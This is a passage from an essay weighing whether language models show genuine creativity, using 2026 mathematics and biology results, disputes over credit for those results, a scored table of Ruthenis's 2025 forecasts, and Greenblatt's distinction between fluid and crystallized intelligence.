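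Solving a problem is also different from choosing one. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, it would be more surprising than many of the proofs, because the research agents whose papers reviewers rejected did worst at choosing what to investigate.

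It is often hard to tell whose ideas a result contains. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. In *AI #197*, thezvi mentions an OpenAI mathematics paper that may build new theory rather than just solve a known problem. Building new theory would be closer to inventing a field than any other example here, but critics dispute the paper's originality because of work they say it should have cited.

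Alpöge, now at Anthropic, announced in November that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that researchers have since verified the proof. The summary takes that report from the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, and a result this important needs better confirmation. The number theorist Ana Caraiani described the claimed proof as largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built. That is a fair point about credit, but human mathematicians also rely on structures that others built.

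Similar doubts apply to a discovery in biology. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If Claude relied on those findings, it may have helped complete the discovery without coming up with the main idea.

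### How Ruthenis's forecasts have done

Ruthenis made several predictions in *A Bear Case* in 2025 that we can now compare with events.

| Forecast | By the end of November 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Astra nearly completed the hardest tier, which Epoch AI added after the forecast, in September 2026 | Broadly right, but too early |
| Longer reasoning probably won't lead to mathematics being solved | Models have solved many open problems, but fail at most of those they try | Not yet refuted |
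| Training by trial and reward won't generalise much beyond tasks that are easy to check | The greatest successes are in mathematics, programming and games | Mostly right so far |
| Reports of models making discoveries by themselves will prove misleading or selective | There are serious disputes over credit, but many of the proofs have passed a computer check | Too sweeping |
| Evidence during 2025 will leave little room for more optimistic views | Optimistic views have gained support | Wrong |
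| Language models will still be only tools in the 2030s | | Too early to judge |

The fourth forecast matters most to the idea of a core. Ruthenis based it partly on a case in which scientists gave a model a problem they already knew was ripe for solving, then picked the right hypothesis from several it produced. He estimated that choosing the problem was about 90% of the work. This may be a good objection to the enzyme discovery, but it works less well against a computer-checked proof, because nobody has to recognise the good idea among the bad ones.

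He had also argued in 2023 that many people had tried to get breakthroughs from the models and failed, which was some evidence that the models' ideas were only variations on people's existing ideas. By the same reasoning, breakthroughs should count as some evidence against his view. They may count for little if they occur only in mathematics, where training can reward correct answers. A 9% success rate on selected problems is also far from solving mathematics, the exception he had allowed for.

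### Adapting quickly and learning slowly

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks language models have some fluid intelligence, but less than their results suggest. In people, crystallized and fluid intelligence go together because everyone has limited time to learn and limited memory. A model can train for much longer and remember much more, so we overestimate its ability to adapt when we see how much it can do.

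Greenblatt also distinguishes adapting to something new within a short task from learning efficiently over a long period, and thinks the models are relatively better at the first. The results of 2026 fit this well. People can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, and Astra plays them about as efficiently as people do, or more efficiently. The agents that failed to write acceptable research papers had six days and didn't learn enough from their early failures to change course.

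A simpler explanation is that models have rarely trained on tasks lasting several days. People need practice at long projects too, and students who have only written short essays often struggle with their first long one. Greenblatt partly accepts this, but he thinks someone who had only done varied eight-hour projects would probably manage a year-long one after a difficult start, whereas current models learn too inefficiently from experience to do the same. He still expects AI to automate AI research before it matches people in fluid intelligence, because much of that research may not require a lot of it.

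### Which results would change someone's mind

Ruthenis can explain Astra's scores by supposing that Astra trained on similar games, and the mathematical proofs by supposing that they recombine known methods. Neither explanation is absurd, but if he can give one after every success, his view makes no prediction about novel tasks. He would find it harder to explain a model that did well at a kind of work that didn't exist when its training ended, especially if the work took weeks and no program could check it.

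Benson-Tilsen's view is compatible with models solving any number of problems, as long as the concepts they use came from people. He puts the chance that the AI companies' current approach leads to AGI by 2030 below 4%. The clearest evidence against his view would be a model introducing a concept it hadn't been given, which mathematicians then found useful for problems the model had never seen. OpenAI's theory-building paper might be a first example, if its critics are wrong about the missing citations.

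Demski thinks models are already slightly creative, which is consistent with low success rates and very uneven performance. He expects creativity to improve as models grow and developers work on it, so several years of heavy investment without any improvement on long, unfamiliar tasks would be evidence against his view.

People who think the models already have a core can blame many failures on poor memory or a bad harness, and the gap between Astra's two scores shows that they are sometimes right. That explanation would fail if a model had a good memory, plenty of time and the same information as a person, but couldn't learn an unfamiliar job that most people learn in a month. Greenblatt would expect today's models to fail this test, but he would be surprised if they did equally badly at unfamiliar tasks that take an hour.
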